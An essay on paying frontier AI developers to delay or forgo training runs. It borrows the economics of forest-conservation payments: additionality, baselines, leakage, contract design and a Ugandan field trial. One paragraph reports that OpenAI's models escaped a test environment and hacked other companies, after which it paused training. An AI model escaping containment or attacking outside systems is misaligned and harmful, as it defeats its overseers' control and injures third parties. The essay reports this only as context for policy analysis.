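# Paying Frontier AI Developers Not to Train: Additionality and the Evidence from Avoided Deforestation

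## What paying a developer not to train would involve

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Paying such a company not to train means giving it money to cancel or postpone work on its next model. The buyer, which might be a government, a coalition or a philanthropist, wants time for safety research and public oversight to catch up with the technology.

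Climate policy has used the same kind of purchase for about two decades. Governments and companies have paid landholders, and sometimes whole countries, to leave forest standing that they might otherwise have cleared. In both cases the buyer pays for something not to happen, and nobody can observe whether it would have happened without the money. The buyer may therefore be paying to protect a forest that was never in danger, or to prevent a training run that the developer never meant to start.

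### What a contract could buy

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from very large datasets. Later stages adapt and strengthen it. One of these is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. A frontier training run is a large computation, in either pretraining or a later stage, meant to produce a model at or beyond the current frontier.

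A contract would need a more precise line than that. One model is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), though it relies on prohibition rather than payment. Its definition of a training run includes any process that optimises a model's parameters, and it sets limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of the computation. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance approval above 10²². For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³. A buyer would want that lower limit too, since a developer paid only to forgo its next pretraining run could keep improving its existing model. Any fixed limit also becomes less restrictive over time. The draft cites a trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit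 would, after two years, allow a model that would have needed nine times the limit at signing.

The simplest commitment a developer could sell is not to start a particular training run, though it could replace that run with a slightly different one. It could instead sell a delay, which is easy to state in months but meaningful only relative to the date the run would have started without payment.

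A third possibility is a cap on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a developer's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, which all use the same chips. A cap on the capability share would cover both a large training run and the many experiments leading up to it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such a cap as a policy, without any payment. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and companies would then shift compute away from capability research. In their example, that research falls from 64% of a company's compute to about a fifth, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion",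 a runaway acceleration of progress once AI systems do the research, by a year, though they acknowledge that the estimate is rough. There would certainly be compute for a cap to restrict, since *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) estimates that at least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending in 2026 goes to uses other than serving paying customers.

Finally, the buyer could pay the developer either to leave its chips idle or to use them to serve customers. Idle chips earn nothing, so the buyer would have to cover their whole cost. Using the chips to serve customers brings in revenue, which lowers the price of the contract but leaves the developer with more money for training once the contract ends.

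### The July 2026 statement

Developers have begun to talk about slowing down. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 a week later, according to a US congressman who endorsed it (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. But the signers made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's, according to a tally against LinkedIn headcounts reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi).

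The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed within a jurisdiction. As Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They also did not ask for money. The obstacles they named were a lack of tools and competitive pressure on both companies and countries.

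A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By September AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had by then also made new commitments, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. The more willing developers are to slow down for their own reasons, the greater the risk that a buyer pays them for what they would have done anyway.

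### The case for paying, and the proposals so far

Paying a developer not to train requires the developer's consent but no new prohibition. A legislature that cannot agree on a ban might still approve funding, and a government with no power to regulate a company abroad could still offer it a contract. A philanthropist, who has no regulatory power, could also offer one. A coalition of governments could pay all the leading developers together, and in principle a leading developer could pay a competitor that is behind it to wait.

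Payment can also answer a developer that says it cannot afford to stop alone, but how well depends on what the developer means. Money can replace lost revenue and cover the cost of chips and staff, but developers say they worry chiefly about rivals. Anthropic, quoted by Lawfare, said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Paying one developer does not hold back the others. To address this worry, a buyer would have to sign several developers at once, with each contract conditional on the others, or pay one developer enough to make up for losing its lead.

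Some critics distrust any scheme that depends on developers' consent. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that a plan that needs Sam Altman's agreement is probably the wrong one, and that the right plans will draw loud objections from the heads of AI companies. This concern applies especially to payments, because a developer that can refuse a deal can also offer only the restraint that costs it least.

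Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for paying AI developers to pause, with a price, a baseline and a method of verification. Forum users have suggested buying AI projects and retiring them, or paying researchers to sign contracts not to do similar work, but their discussions go little further than asking how much money would be needed. In the most similar proposals, the developers themselves would pay. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, and the replies to it suggest that companies offer their own staff paid leave during a pause and buy back shares that a pause would devalue. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes that a regulator cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Developers would pay for permission to train, but could sell spare permits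 to each other.

### How payments for standing forest work

REDD stands for "reduced emissions from deforestation and forest degradation". The plus sign in REDD+ refers to the later addition of conservation, sustainable management and tree planting. Robinson, Somerville and Albers (2019), in *The economics of REDD through an incidence of burdens and benefits lens*, trace REDD to a gap in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for new trees in poorer ones, but not by paying to keep existing trees. Costa Rica and Papua New Guinea proposed rewarding countries that cut deforestation below a baseline rate, and negotiators took up the idea at the 2007 climate talks in Bali. More than 300 projects in 64 countries followed.

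The textbook scheme is a voluntary sale. A landowner who would earn more from crops than from trees will clear the land. The buyer offers just enough to make keeping the forest the better choice, and only if the carbon is worth more than the payment. The lowest price the owner will accept is the opportunity cost, meaning what the owner gives up by not clearing.

The parties to the sale first set a baseline, the amount of forest that would disappear without the payment. They then monitor how much does disappear and convert the difference into credits, usually one for each tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. Finally, the buyer pays for the credits. Suppose the baseline for a property is 20 hectares cleared a year and the owner clears 8. The owner receives credit for the other 12 hectares. If each hectare holds carbon equal to 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the owner has 6,000 credits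 to sell.

Early studies described avoided deforestation as a cheap and quick way to cut emissions. According to Robinson and colleagues, many of them underestimated or left out the cost of preparing a country to take part, monitoring, and keeping loggers out year after year. Ownership also complicated payments. African governments claim title to more than 94% of the continent's forested land, but much of the clearing is done by people who have no legal right to the land and therefore no right to a payment for sparing it. The AI case looks simpler in this respect, since the company that would sign the contract also decides how its chips are used.

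### Five conditions

**Additionality.** Restraint is additional if it would not have happened without the payment. A position paper from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, lists additionality among the usual criteria for a legitimate carbon credit (EIA, 2026). Preserving a forest on a slope too steep to farm is not additional, because the owner would have left it alone anyway. Nor is a pause sold by a developer that could not have begun training because its new data centre is a year late. Salzman and Weisbach (2024) argue in *The Additionality Double Standard* that this problem arises whenever a government subsidises an activity, not only in carbon markets.

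**Baseline.** To judge additionality, the parties must estimate what would have happened without the payment, and the seller gains by pushing that estimate up. If the landowner in the example above had persuaded the buyer to accept a baseline of 40 hectares, the landowner would have earned 16,000 credits instead of 6,000 while still clearing 8 hectares. An AI developer could inflate its baseline by announcing an enormous training run shortly before negotiations open. Such baseline gaming may be easier in AI than in forestry, because forest baselines draw on years of past clearing, whereas each frontier run is new and the plans for it are internal to the company.

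**Leakage** occurs when forgone activity happens elsewhere. A logging crew shut out of one forest may move to the next valley, and when a developer stops training, its customers and investors may go to a rival that trains in its place. Lifland and colleagues argue that restraint in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. If so, leakage to China could be negative, meaning that a month of American restraint would remove more than a month of training from the world. Gan's model allows for both effects. Its follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge spreading from the leader, so it slows as the gap closes, but it still catches a halted leader in 12 months.

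**Verification.** Someone other than the seller has to check that the restraint took place. For forests, this can mean comparing satellite images from year to year. For AI, an auditor could go through records of how a company used its chips, as in Larsen and Dean's scheme. Verification establishes only what happened, so even a perfect image of a standing forest can't show whether anyone was going to cut it down.

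**Permanence.** The last condition is that the forgone activity does not simply happen later. A landholder may clear the trees in the year after the payments stop. A developer may resume training when its contract expires, and by then it may have more chips. In Gan's calibration, compute doubles every six months whether or not training is paused, and the research capacity it supports doubles every year. At full speed, development takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a 12-month pause at the start of that period, the growth equation gives an arrival at about month 23, a delay of a little over five months. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, but the delay would be shorter than the pause whenever data centres keep growing while training stops.

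### Counting effective restraint

A simple piece of accounting puts the conditions together:

effective restraint = contracted restraint × additional share × (1 − leakage) × share that lasts

An inflated baseline lowers the additional share. The formula has no separate term for verification because it assumes that the seller kept its promise. If an audit finds that the seller did not, the number of contracted months is reduced to the number it delivered.

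Suppose, using illustrative factors rather than measured ones, that a buyer pays 10 billion dollars for a 12-month delay. The additional share is 0.3, leakage is 0.4, which leaves 0.6, and half of the delay lasts. The buyer gets 12 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.08 effective months. The nominal price was 0.83 billion dollars a month, but the effective price is about 9.3 billion, eleven times as much, even though none of the three factors looks disastrous on its own. An effective month removes a month of this developer's training from the world's total, but it delays the frontier by a month only if this developer was setting the pace.

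The factors can also interact. A longer pause gives rivals more time to take the seller's place, and a seller that has lost its lead has more reason to hurry once the contract ends, so higher leakage can come with a lower lasting share. Averages across several sellers can also give the wrong total. Suppose the 12 months come from two developers, six months each. The first leads the field and was about to train, so its additional share is 0.5, but rivals replace 70% of the training it forgoes. The second had planned little training, so its additional share is 0.1, and rivals replace only 10%. The averages are the same as before, 0.3 for the additional share and 0.4 for leakage, and half the delay still lasts. But the first seller contributes 0.45 effective months and the second 0.27, for a total of 0.72 instead of 1.08. This raises the price of an effective month to about 13.9 billion dollars.

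## Economic models of paying for restraint

When a buyer offers to pay for restraint, the sellers know their own plans far better than the buyer does. Economists who model forest payments start from the adverse selection this causes, in which the offer attracts the sellers who would give up least by accepting.

### Who accepts a flat offer

Suppose developers have announced ten frontier training runs. Six will be late or never happen because the chips have not arrived or the money has run out, so giving them up costs nothing. The other four would go ahead, and giving them up would cost their developers 1, 2, 3 and 6 billion dollars. The buyer cannot tell the runs apart and offers 3 billion dollars for each run a developer forgoes.

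A developer accepts if the offer at least covers its cost of forgoing the run. All six idle runs therefore enter the scheme, along with the three real runs that cost 1, 2 and 3 billion dollars to forgo. The developer whose cost is 6 billion refuses and trains. The buyer spends 27 billion dollars on nine contracts and prevents three runs, which works out to 9 billion per run prevented.

Van Benthem and Kerr (2011), in *Bigger is Better*, derive the general rule for forests:

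average cost = price × (1 + non-additional contracts ÷ additional contracts)

In the example this is 3 × (1 + 6/3) = 9. Other offers give the following results, in billions of dollars.

| Offer per run | Contracts | Runs prevented | Total payment | Cost per run prevented | Share of contracts that change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 86% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 75% |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 9 | 67% |
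| 6 | 10 | 4 | 60 | 15 | 60% |

Raising the offer from 2 to 3 billion prevents one more run. Its developer gives up 3 billion, but the buyer spends an extra 11 billion because it also pays the higher price to the eight sellers that would have signed for less. Lowering the offer saves money but raises the share of sellers that would not have trained anyway, since a low price drives away only those that would lose something by not training. Van Benthem and Kerr, in *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs*, show that paying less than full value for each carbon credit likewise raises the share of bad credits, although it can still give the buyer more for its money. Carbon-market reformers have often recommended such discounts as a way to weed out bad credits.

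Their forest model assigns each plot a profit that its owner would make by clearing it. A payment changes the decision only for owners whose profit is between zero and the payment, since those with a negative profit would keep the trees anyway and those with a profit above the payment would still clear them. In the main simulation, about 84% of plots would not be cleared even without a payment. The buyer estimates each plot's profit, with some error, and pays 0.5 for sparing each plot it expects the owner to clear. With perfect estimates, each avoided clearing costs 0.5. When the error has a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 1 for the profits, the cost per avoided clearing doubles and half of the payments go to plots that nobody would have cleared.

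Errors do this much damage because safe plots greatly outnumber threatened ones. *Optimal Contracts for Discouraging Deforestation with Risk Averse Agents* (Mason, 2018) reports that the United States had about 400 million acres of non-federal forest, of which owners cleared an average of 1.3 million a year between 1982 and 1997. In AI, the equivalent figure would be the share of announced runs that developers would actually carry out on schedule. If only one of the runs in the example were idle, instead of six, the 3-billion offer would cost 4 billion per run prevented. Selection can also favour sellers whose activity is growing. Emissions rose 49% at Chinese manufacturers that sold carbon offsets, and VoxDev attributes 70% of that rise to fast-growing firms being more likely to join.

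### Stricter baselines and larger contracts

*Asymmetric information and contract design for payments for environmental services* lists three remedies for a buyer that knows less than its sellers: collect observable facts that are correlated with the sellers' costs, offer a menu of contracts, or hold an auction.

For AI, the observable facts might include chips already delivered, power already connected and staff already hired. Suppose the buyer pays only for runs that have all of these. Four of the six idle runs fail the test, but so does the real run that would cost 1 billion dollars to forgo, because its developer planned to rent chips at short notice. The buyer signs four contracts for 12 billion dollars and prevents two runs. The cost per run prevented falls from 9 billion to 6 billion dollars, but the developer that planned to rent chips goes ahead and trains. Van Benthem and Kerr find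 the same trade-off in forests, where stricter baselines generally improve the quality of credits but lose some real reductions. They conclude that every efficient policy acceptable to both buyers and sellers includes a stricter baseline, a discounted price or both.

A contract can also adjust the baseline for events outside the seller's control. Kerr (2012), in *The Economics of International Policy Agreements to Reduce Emissions from Deforestation*, notes that an agreement could in theory exclude changes in forest loss caused by commodity prices or large fires. A contract with an AI developer could similarly tie the baseline to chip deliveries, so that the developer would not earn credit for a pause caused by a chip shortage.

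The buyer can also enlarge the contract by setting a single baseline for all of an owner's land and requiring the owner to enter all of it or none. Errors on individual plots then partly cancel out, and the owner cannot enter only the plots where the buyer's estimate is too generous. In van Benthem and Kerr's simulation, the share of credits that represent no avoided clearing falls from 45% with single-plot contracts to 27% with ten-plot contracts and 2% with hundred-plot contracts. Avoided clearing rises from 5.3 to almost 9 plots in every hundred.

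If one company owned all ten runs in the earlier example, the buyer could set a baseline of four runs and pay 3 billion dollars for each run below it. The company would forgo the three cheapest real runs and collect 9 billion, so each prevented run would cost the buyer only 3 billion. If the buyer overestimated and set the baseline at five, each prevented run would cost 4 billion. With a baseline of three, the company would just break even. With a baseline of two, it would decline the offer and carry out all four runs.

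This is a reason for contracts that cover a developer's whole training programme, but averaging helps much less with a few large runs than with a hundred plots. Moving from one plot to two lowers the wasted share only from 45% to 43%. The simulation also assumes that errors are independent, whereas a buyer that misjudged the supply of chips would misjudge every developer's plans in the same direction. Combining plots in one contract can even do harm when clearing many of them is worth about as much as the buyer is offering. If the baseline is slightly strict, the owner then withdraws every plot, including those that a separate contract would have saved.

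### Menus and auctions

A menu of contracts lets the buyer learn about sellers from the contract each one picks. Suppose a buyer pays two developers for each month of a year in which they do no frontier training. The first is short of chips and would be idle for six months anyway. It could forgo training in each of the other six for 1 billion dollars. The second would train all year. It could forgo three months for 1 billion each and every further month for 4 billion. A flat payment of 1 billion per idle month costs the buyer 15 billion, with 12 billion going to the first developer and 3 billion to the second, and buys nine additional months without training.

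Suppose the buyer now offers two contracts. The first pays 1 billion per idle month, up to three months. The second pays 1.5 billion per idle month, but only for months beyond the sixth. The busy developer takes the first contract and breaks even. The developer short of chips could also take the first and collect 3 billion for months it would have spent idle anyway. The second contract pays it 9 billion for six additional months that cost it 6 billion, which leaves the same 3 billion profit, so it is willing to choose that one. The buyer gets the same nine months for 12 billion instead of 15 billion. Economists call the 3 billion profit an information rent, the amount a seller must receive to give up the advantage of its private knowledge.

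Mason and Plantinga (2013), in *The additionality problem with offsets*, simulated such a menu for American landowners. To add 61 million acres of forest, the government would spend $5.3 billion less than under a uniform subsidy, while landowners' costs would rise by only $110 million. Kerr puts the funder's saving at 70–80%, but warns that it may not carry over to other settings. In the simulation, the landowners who already kept the most forest could also add more at very low cost, so they had reason to accept a strict baseline in return for a higher price. The buyer also has to know how costs are distributed among sellers, and it can offer the menu only once, because sellers would otherwise expect it to use their first choice against them later.

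A buyer of AI restraint has no such population to study. *Simple and Approximately Optimal Contracts for Payment for Ecosystem Services* partly addresses this problem with a contract that pays a constant price per unit. It guarantees the buyer at least half of the best achievable payoff, even if the buyer doesn't know how sellers' baselines are distributed. By contrast, the conditional contracts that forest programmes commonly use can perform arbitrarily badly when the forest's environmental value is neither very high nor very low.

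The buyer's choice of what to reward also changes who profits. In Chiroleu-Assouline, Poudou and Roussel's (2018) *Designing REDD+ contracts to resolve additionality issues*, information rents go to the countries that intended to clear least if payments are based on measured deforestation, and to those that intended to clear most if payments are for adopting policies. The paper recommends a menu of contracts that leads countries with high projected deforestation to choose the policy contract. In AI, this would mean paying the developers with the largest training plans for measures such as an audited cap on research compute, and paying the others for compute left unused.

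In a reverse auction, sellers bid the lowest payment they would accept, and the buyer takes the cheapest bids. If a buyer applied this naively to the ten runs and wanted three contracts, the owners of idle runs could underbid everyone else and win all three, so the buyer would prevent no runs. It would have to accept seven bids before it prevented a single one.

Making bidders honest would not stop the buyer from paying for idle runs. A standard method is to pay every winner the lowest losing bid, so that a winner's own bid doesn't affect its payment. To reach the three cheapest real runs, the buyer would have to accept nine bids and pay each winner 6 billion dollars, for a total of 54 billion, or 18 billion per run prevented. Owners of idle runs would reveal them by bidding zero, but only because they expected to be paid anyway. Kerr describes a more refined auction, designed by the economist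 Montero, in which rebates make honest bidding the best strategy. She objects that it works as a single round, which is unrealistic between countries that will negotiate again.

### Raising the baseline and breaking the contract

The models so far treat a seller's plans as fixed, but a seller that expects an offer can change them. Suppose the buyer will use this year's training as the baseline for a three-year contract and, each year, pay 3 billion dollars for every run below it. A developer could carry out an extra run this year at a loss of 600 million dollars, return to its normal plans and collect an additional 9 billion over the contract. The prospect of payment would then have caused a training run. If the baseline were an average of five years of compute, the extra run would raise it by only a fifth as much, but the developer would still collect an additional 1.8 billion.

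Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues show that existing REDD+ rules give some countries a reason to inflate their baselines. Guyana lost about 0.03% of its forest a year between 2000 and 2009, but its agreement with Norway used a baseline of 0.275%. A buyer can remove the incentive by using only data from before anyone expected a payment. This works fairly well for forests because they change slowly. But if compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a two-year-old AI baseline would be a sixteenth of current capacity.

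Either party may break the deal after signing. A seller can resume the activity once it has been paid, and a buyer can stop paying or demand a new baseline after the seller has held back. If the parties are in different countries, no court may be able to enforce the contract. Cordero Salas, Roe and Sohngen (2012), in *Addressing Additionality in REDD Contracts when Formal Enforcement is Absent*, study contracts that hold only because each side wants the relationship to continue. In their solution, every payment is contingent and none is guaranteed in advance.

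A simple case shows when this is enough. Suppose a pause costs a developer 1 billion dollars a month, the buyer pays at the end of each month, and both sides give next month 90% of the weight they give this one. If the buyer withholds a payment, it saves that money once but loses the benefit of every later pause. It does better to keep paying as long as the payment is no more than 90% of what a month's pause is worth to it. Since the payment must also cover the developer's cost, the deal can last if a month's pause is worth at least 1.11 billion to the buyer. If either side might walk away after some breakthrough, and the weight on next month drops to 50%, a month's pause has to be worth 2 billion. Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues report the same pattern in the forest literature, where such contracts can reach efficient levels of restraint only if conservation is worth enough relative to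 what the owner gives up.

A seller who is paid at the end of the month must be able to afford the wait. MacKenzie, Ohndorf and Palmer (2015) model forest contracts in which the seller needs money up front to do the work and may then break the agreement. In their model, if the buyer bears the loss when the forest disappears, the parties store less carbon than would be efficient.

When the penalty for breaking a contract is weak, adverse selection returns after signing. IGC's *Contract and market design for land-based carbon offsets* treats such a contract as an option. A farmer signs, waits to see how crop prices move, and complies only if farming turns out badly, so many farmers sign but few of them comply. A developer could likewise collect the money when its research was going poorly and break the contract when a large training run looked promising.

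### Why a buyer may wait and a seller may threaten

*The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, 2013) models a market in which conservation often fails even though nobody has private information and no contract is broken. A forest owner can profit from cutting, but the buyer would lose more than the owner would gain, so some price would suit both. However, the buyer already enjoys the standing forest and has no reason to pay while the owner leaves it alone. The buyer would pay at once if the owner were certain to cut, but an owner who was certain of being paid would wait, and then the buyer would not need to pay.

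The only stable outcome is one in which both sides act at random. In each period, the buyer purchases just often enough to make the owner indifferent between cutting and waiting, and the owner cuts just often enough to make the buyer indifferent between paying and waiting. For a training run that is worth $2 billion to its developer and would cause the buyer a $10 billion loss, with a price of $6 billion and a discount of 10% per quarter, Harstad's formulas give a probability of about 6% that the buyer purchases each quarter. If it does not, the developer trains with a probability of 13%. The run eventually goes ahead about 69% of the time, although both sides would have gained from a sale.

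The seller in this market has a strong incentive to make the harmful activity more profitable, but none to make restraint more valuable. If the value of the training run doubles to $4 billion and the price stays the same, the buyer's probability of purchase rises from about 6% to 22% a quarter, and the seller's expected payoff doubles. A forest owner can make logging more profitable by building roads. A developer could make a training run more profitable by buying chips or signing up customers for the next model, which would also be useful if no buyer for restraint came forward.

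Having more potential buyers speeds up deforestation, because each hopes that another will pay and the owner has to cut faster to make any of them act. A coalition would therefore do better to appoint one buyer than to let governments and philanthropists approach AI developers separately.

Harstad also compares buying with leasing, which means paying for one period at a time. After each lease the waiting and threatening begin again, so in his model the owner eventually cuts. The published version, *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad 2016), finds that leasing is still the better choice when cutting is very profitable and protecting the forest would be expensive for the buyer. A paid delay of a training run is a lease. The closest equivalent to buying would be acquiring a company and closing down its frontier work, though its researchers could still leave and start again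 elsewhere.

The model fits AI less well in one respect, because a developer that holds back a run while it waits for an offer falls behind its rivals, whereas a forest owner can leave trees standing for a year and lose little. If the developer would rather train now than be paid a quarter later not to train, the buyer in Harstad's model instead pays immediately, because it cannot count on a second chance. The hostage problem is therefore most serious for a developer that has a secure lead or whose run was going to be late anyway.

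### Buying the marginal deposit

Harstad's other model concerns leakage. In *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012), a coalition of countries wants to reduce global fossil fuel use, but other countries do not cooperate. If the coalition burns less fuel, the price falls and the others burn more. If it extracts less, the price rises and the others extract more.

His solution is for the coalition to buy the foreign deposits that are only just worth mining and leave them unmined. Suppose coal sells for 50 dollars a tonne and the other countries own deposits that cost 20, 35, 48 and 52 dollars a tonne to mine. If the coalition closes its own mines and the price rises to 53 dollars, the owner of the 52-dollar deposit starts mining. The coalition can prevent this by first buying the 48-dollar and 52-dollar deposits, which are cheap because they would earn their owners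 almost nothing. A small rise in price then brings no new coal to market. For forests, this means protecting land that is barely profitable to log and land that would become profitable once conservation raised the price of timber.

The equivalent in AI would be to pay the developers just below the frontier as well as the leaders. If a leader pauses, the company most likely to take its place is one that was almost ready to train a competing model, and paying that company not to train may still be cheap. But the coal argument relies on a complete list of deposits, which is possible because geology limits their number. The list of possible frontier developers can keep growing, since any group with enough chips and researchers can join it.

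Payment can also weaken voluntary restraint. In the simplest version of Harstad's model without a market for deposits, three countries join the coalition. If the coalition must compensate each outsider in full, only two join, because staying outside and collecting payment is more attractive. Developers that might have agreed to slow down without payment would face a similar temptation once a buyer appeared. But every country may join when the coalition has to compensate only fuel producers and demand responds little to price.

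### Two developers in a race

In the basic forest models, one owner's profit from clearing does not depend on whether a neighbour clears. For AI developers, the effect of rivals' decisions on profit may be the largest part of the price of restraint. Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 16 billion dollars, and a training run costs 4 billion. If both train, each has an even chance of winning. If both pause, the contest happens later and is worth a quarter less to each. A developer that pauses alone loses the contest and 6 billion dollars of existing business. The payoffs, in billions of dollars, are as follows, with A's first.

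| | B trains | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A trains | 4, 4 | 12, −6 |
| A pauses | −6, 12 | 3, 3 |

If B is going to train, A needs 10 billion dollars to pause, because it would earn 4 billion by training and lose 6 billion by pausing. If B is already committed to pausing, A needs 9 billion, because it would earn 12 billion by training alone and only 3 billion by pausing too. A buyer that signs separate contracts with both must therefore pay at least 18 billion in total.

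A contract that takes effect only if both developers sign removes most of this cost. If A refuses, B is free to train as well, so A cannot gain a lead by refusing. A's payoff is 4 billion if both train and 3 billion if both pause, so it will sign for 1 billion, as will B. The buyer pays 2 billion instead of 18 billion for the same pause.

After signing, A again has an incentive to train alone. A secret run would earn it $12 billion instead of $3 billion, so a buyer with a 50 percent chance of detecting the run would need a penalty of at least $18 billion, including any forfeited payment, to deter it. A conditional contract therefore makes the pause cheap to buy, but most of the difficulty lies in verifying and enforcing it.

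It also gives every signatory a veto. If the buyer values the joint pause at $20 billion and B has signed for $1 billion, A can hold out for up to $19 billion. The buyer could announce the same price for everyone and a firm deadline, but A may doubt that the buyer would abandon the deal. The low price also depends on the contract covering every company that could win. If a third developer outside the deal trains, pausing again costs A and B $10 billion each. Antitrust law may also limit what rivals can agree to.

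*Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race* builds on Tan's (2025) more formal model of such a race, in which two developers decide when to deploy an advanced system. Each deploys early to avoid being second. The expected damage from an unsafe system falls on both developers whoever deploys it, so it does not affect a developer's choice between leading and following. Developers may therefore race even when deployment has a negative expected value for them. Tan calls the range of conditions where this happens the "Suicide Region".

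The payoff table gives a similar result. Suppose any training carries a risk that costs each developer an average of 5 billion dollars. If both train, each now gets −1 billion. A developer that pauses alone gets −11 billion, so it still needs 10 billion to stop while its rival continues, as before. But a joint pause is worth 3 billion to each, and both would sign an all-or-none contract without payment, so a binding agreement may matter more than money to developers that take the danger seriously.

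One remedy in Tan's model is for the leader and the follower to share the gains equally. In the original table, without the risk, the winner would then hand over half of the $16 billion prize. A would need only $2 billion to pause while B trained, or $1 billion if B paused too. The eventual winner, instead of an outside buyer, could therefore supply the money that makes restraint affordable, if it could be held to its promise.

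The matchmaker proposal would charge developers rather than pay them. An intermediary would arrange deals in which developers share chips or data, charge a fee for the extra danger from faster progress, and spend the proceeds on safety research. In the proposal's mathematical model, the dangerous range of conditions disappears in finite time if this research does not also advance capabilities. When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the flow of deals shortens that time by only about 30%, and a developer may deploy before the range has disappeared. If enough of the research advances capabilities, more deals do not solve the problem. The proposal identifies one advantage of a small industry, which is that a developer that cheats its few potential partners risks exclusion from most future deals.

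### Few sellers and new entrants

Several of the remedies used in forest programs work less well when there are few sellers. Baseline errors do not average out, bidders in an auction can guess one another's costs or coordinate, and the buyer has too few examples to design a menu of contracts. But a buyer can negotiate with a handful of developers together and make their contracts conditional on one another, which would be impractical with thousands of landowners.

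But the number of sellers may not stay small. Harstad warns that a market for unused coal would encourage countries to search for new deposits just to sell them, and to invest too much in cheaper extraction. An AI company could likewise raise money, rent chips, hire a well-known team and announce a frontier run in the hope that someone will pay it to stop. If the buyer gives $3 billion to every credible developer and it costs $1 billion to look credible, each entrant makes a profit of $2 billion. More companies will enter until competition for chips and researchers pushes the cost of looking credible up to about $3 billion. Much of that spending would create capacity to train, which the entrants could use if the payments stopped.

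The buyer could pay only developers that were already near the frontier before the scheme became public. Newcomers would then have no reason to enter just to be paid, but they could still enter to train, and they would face fewer active competitors. Harstad suggests buying potential deposits or paying countries not to search for them. The closest equivalent in AI would be to buy up the inputs that every entrant needs, above all advanced chips. That would work only while chipmakers could not expand production to meet the extra demand, because otherwise the buyer's purchases would finance new supply.

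## Field trials of payments to landholders

In theory, a flat offer attracts mostly owners who would have kept their trees anyway. Economists have tested this in a few places by randomly choosing which owners receive the offer. Since only chance separates these owners from the rest, a later difference in tree cover too large to be luck must come from the payments.

### Two years of payments in Uganda

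*Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in 121 villages in western Uganda, where private owners were clearing forest quickly. In 60 villages chosen by public lotteries, a local conservation charity offered forest owners 70,000 shillings (about $28) a year from 2011 to 2013 for each hectare they left uncut. Owners had to enrol all their primary forest. The charity made spot checks and paid in cash at the end of each year. The average owner had two hectares, so could earn $56 a year, about 16% of the median household's income. In the year before the trial, owners had earned an average of $44 from timber products.

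The researchers counted trees on satellite images sharp enough to show individual mature trees. They compared images from the start of the trial with images taken, on average, a year and a half into the programme. Tree cover fell by 9.1% in the villages without payments and by 4.2% in the villages with them, so the offer of payment cut tree loss by about half.

Only 180 of the 564 owners in the paid villages, or 32%, signed up. According to the charity's checks, 88% of those who signed kept their forest. On the land around owners' homes, the programme saved 0.27 hectares per eligible owner, or 0.88 hectares per enrolled owner if the whole effect came from those who enrolled. The larger figure estimates the effect of a signed contract, but a buyer deciding whether to launch a scheme needs the smaller one, because it includes owners who did not sign up.

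The programme halved the loss of trees, which is surprising because only a third of the owners enrolled. Those who enrolled may have been planning to cut more than their neighbours. Some owners who had not enrolled may also have cut less, and a few of them wrongly believed they were in the programme. Given the size of the sample, the difference between a third and a half could also be due to chance.

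### Who signed up

With take-up this low, the result depended heavily on which owners enrolled. Jayachandran and colleagues calculated that the program would have had no effect if the same 32% had been the owners who would have cleared the least. Every enrolled owner would have complied with the contract and been paid, but the villages would have lost as many trees as they would have without the program.

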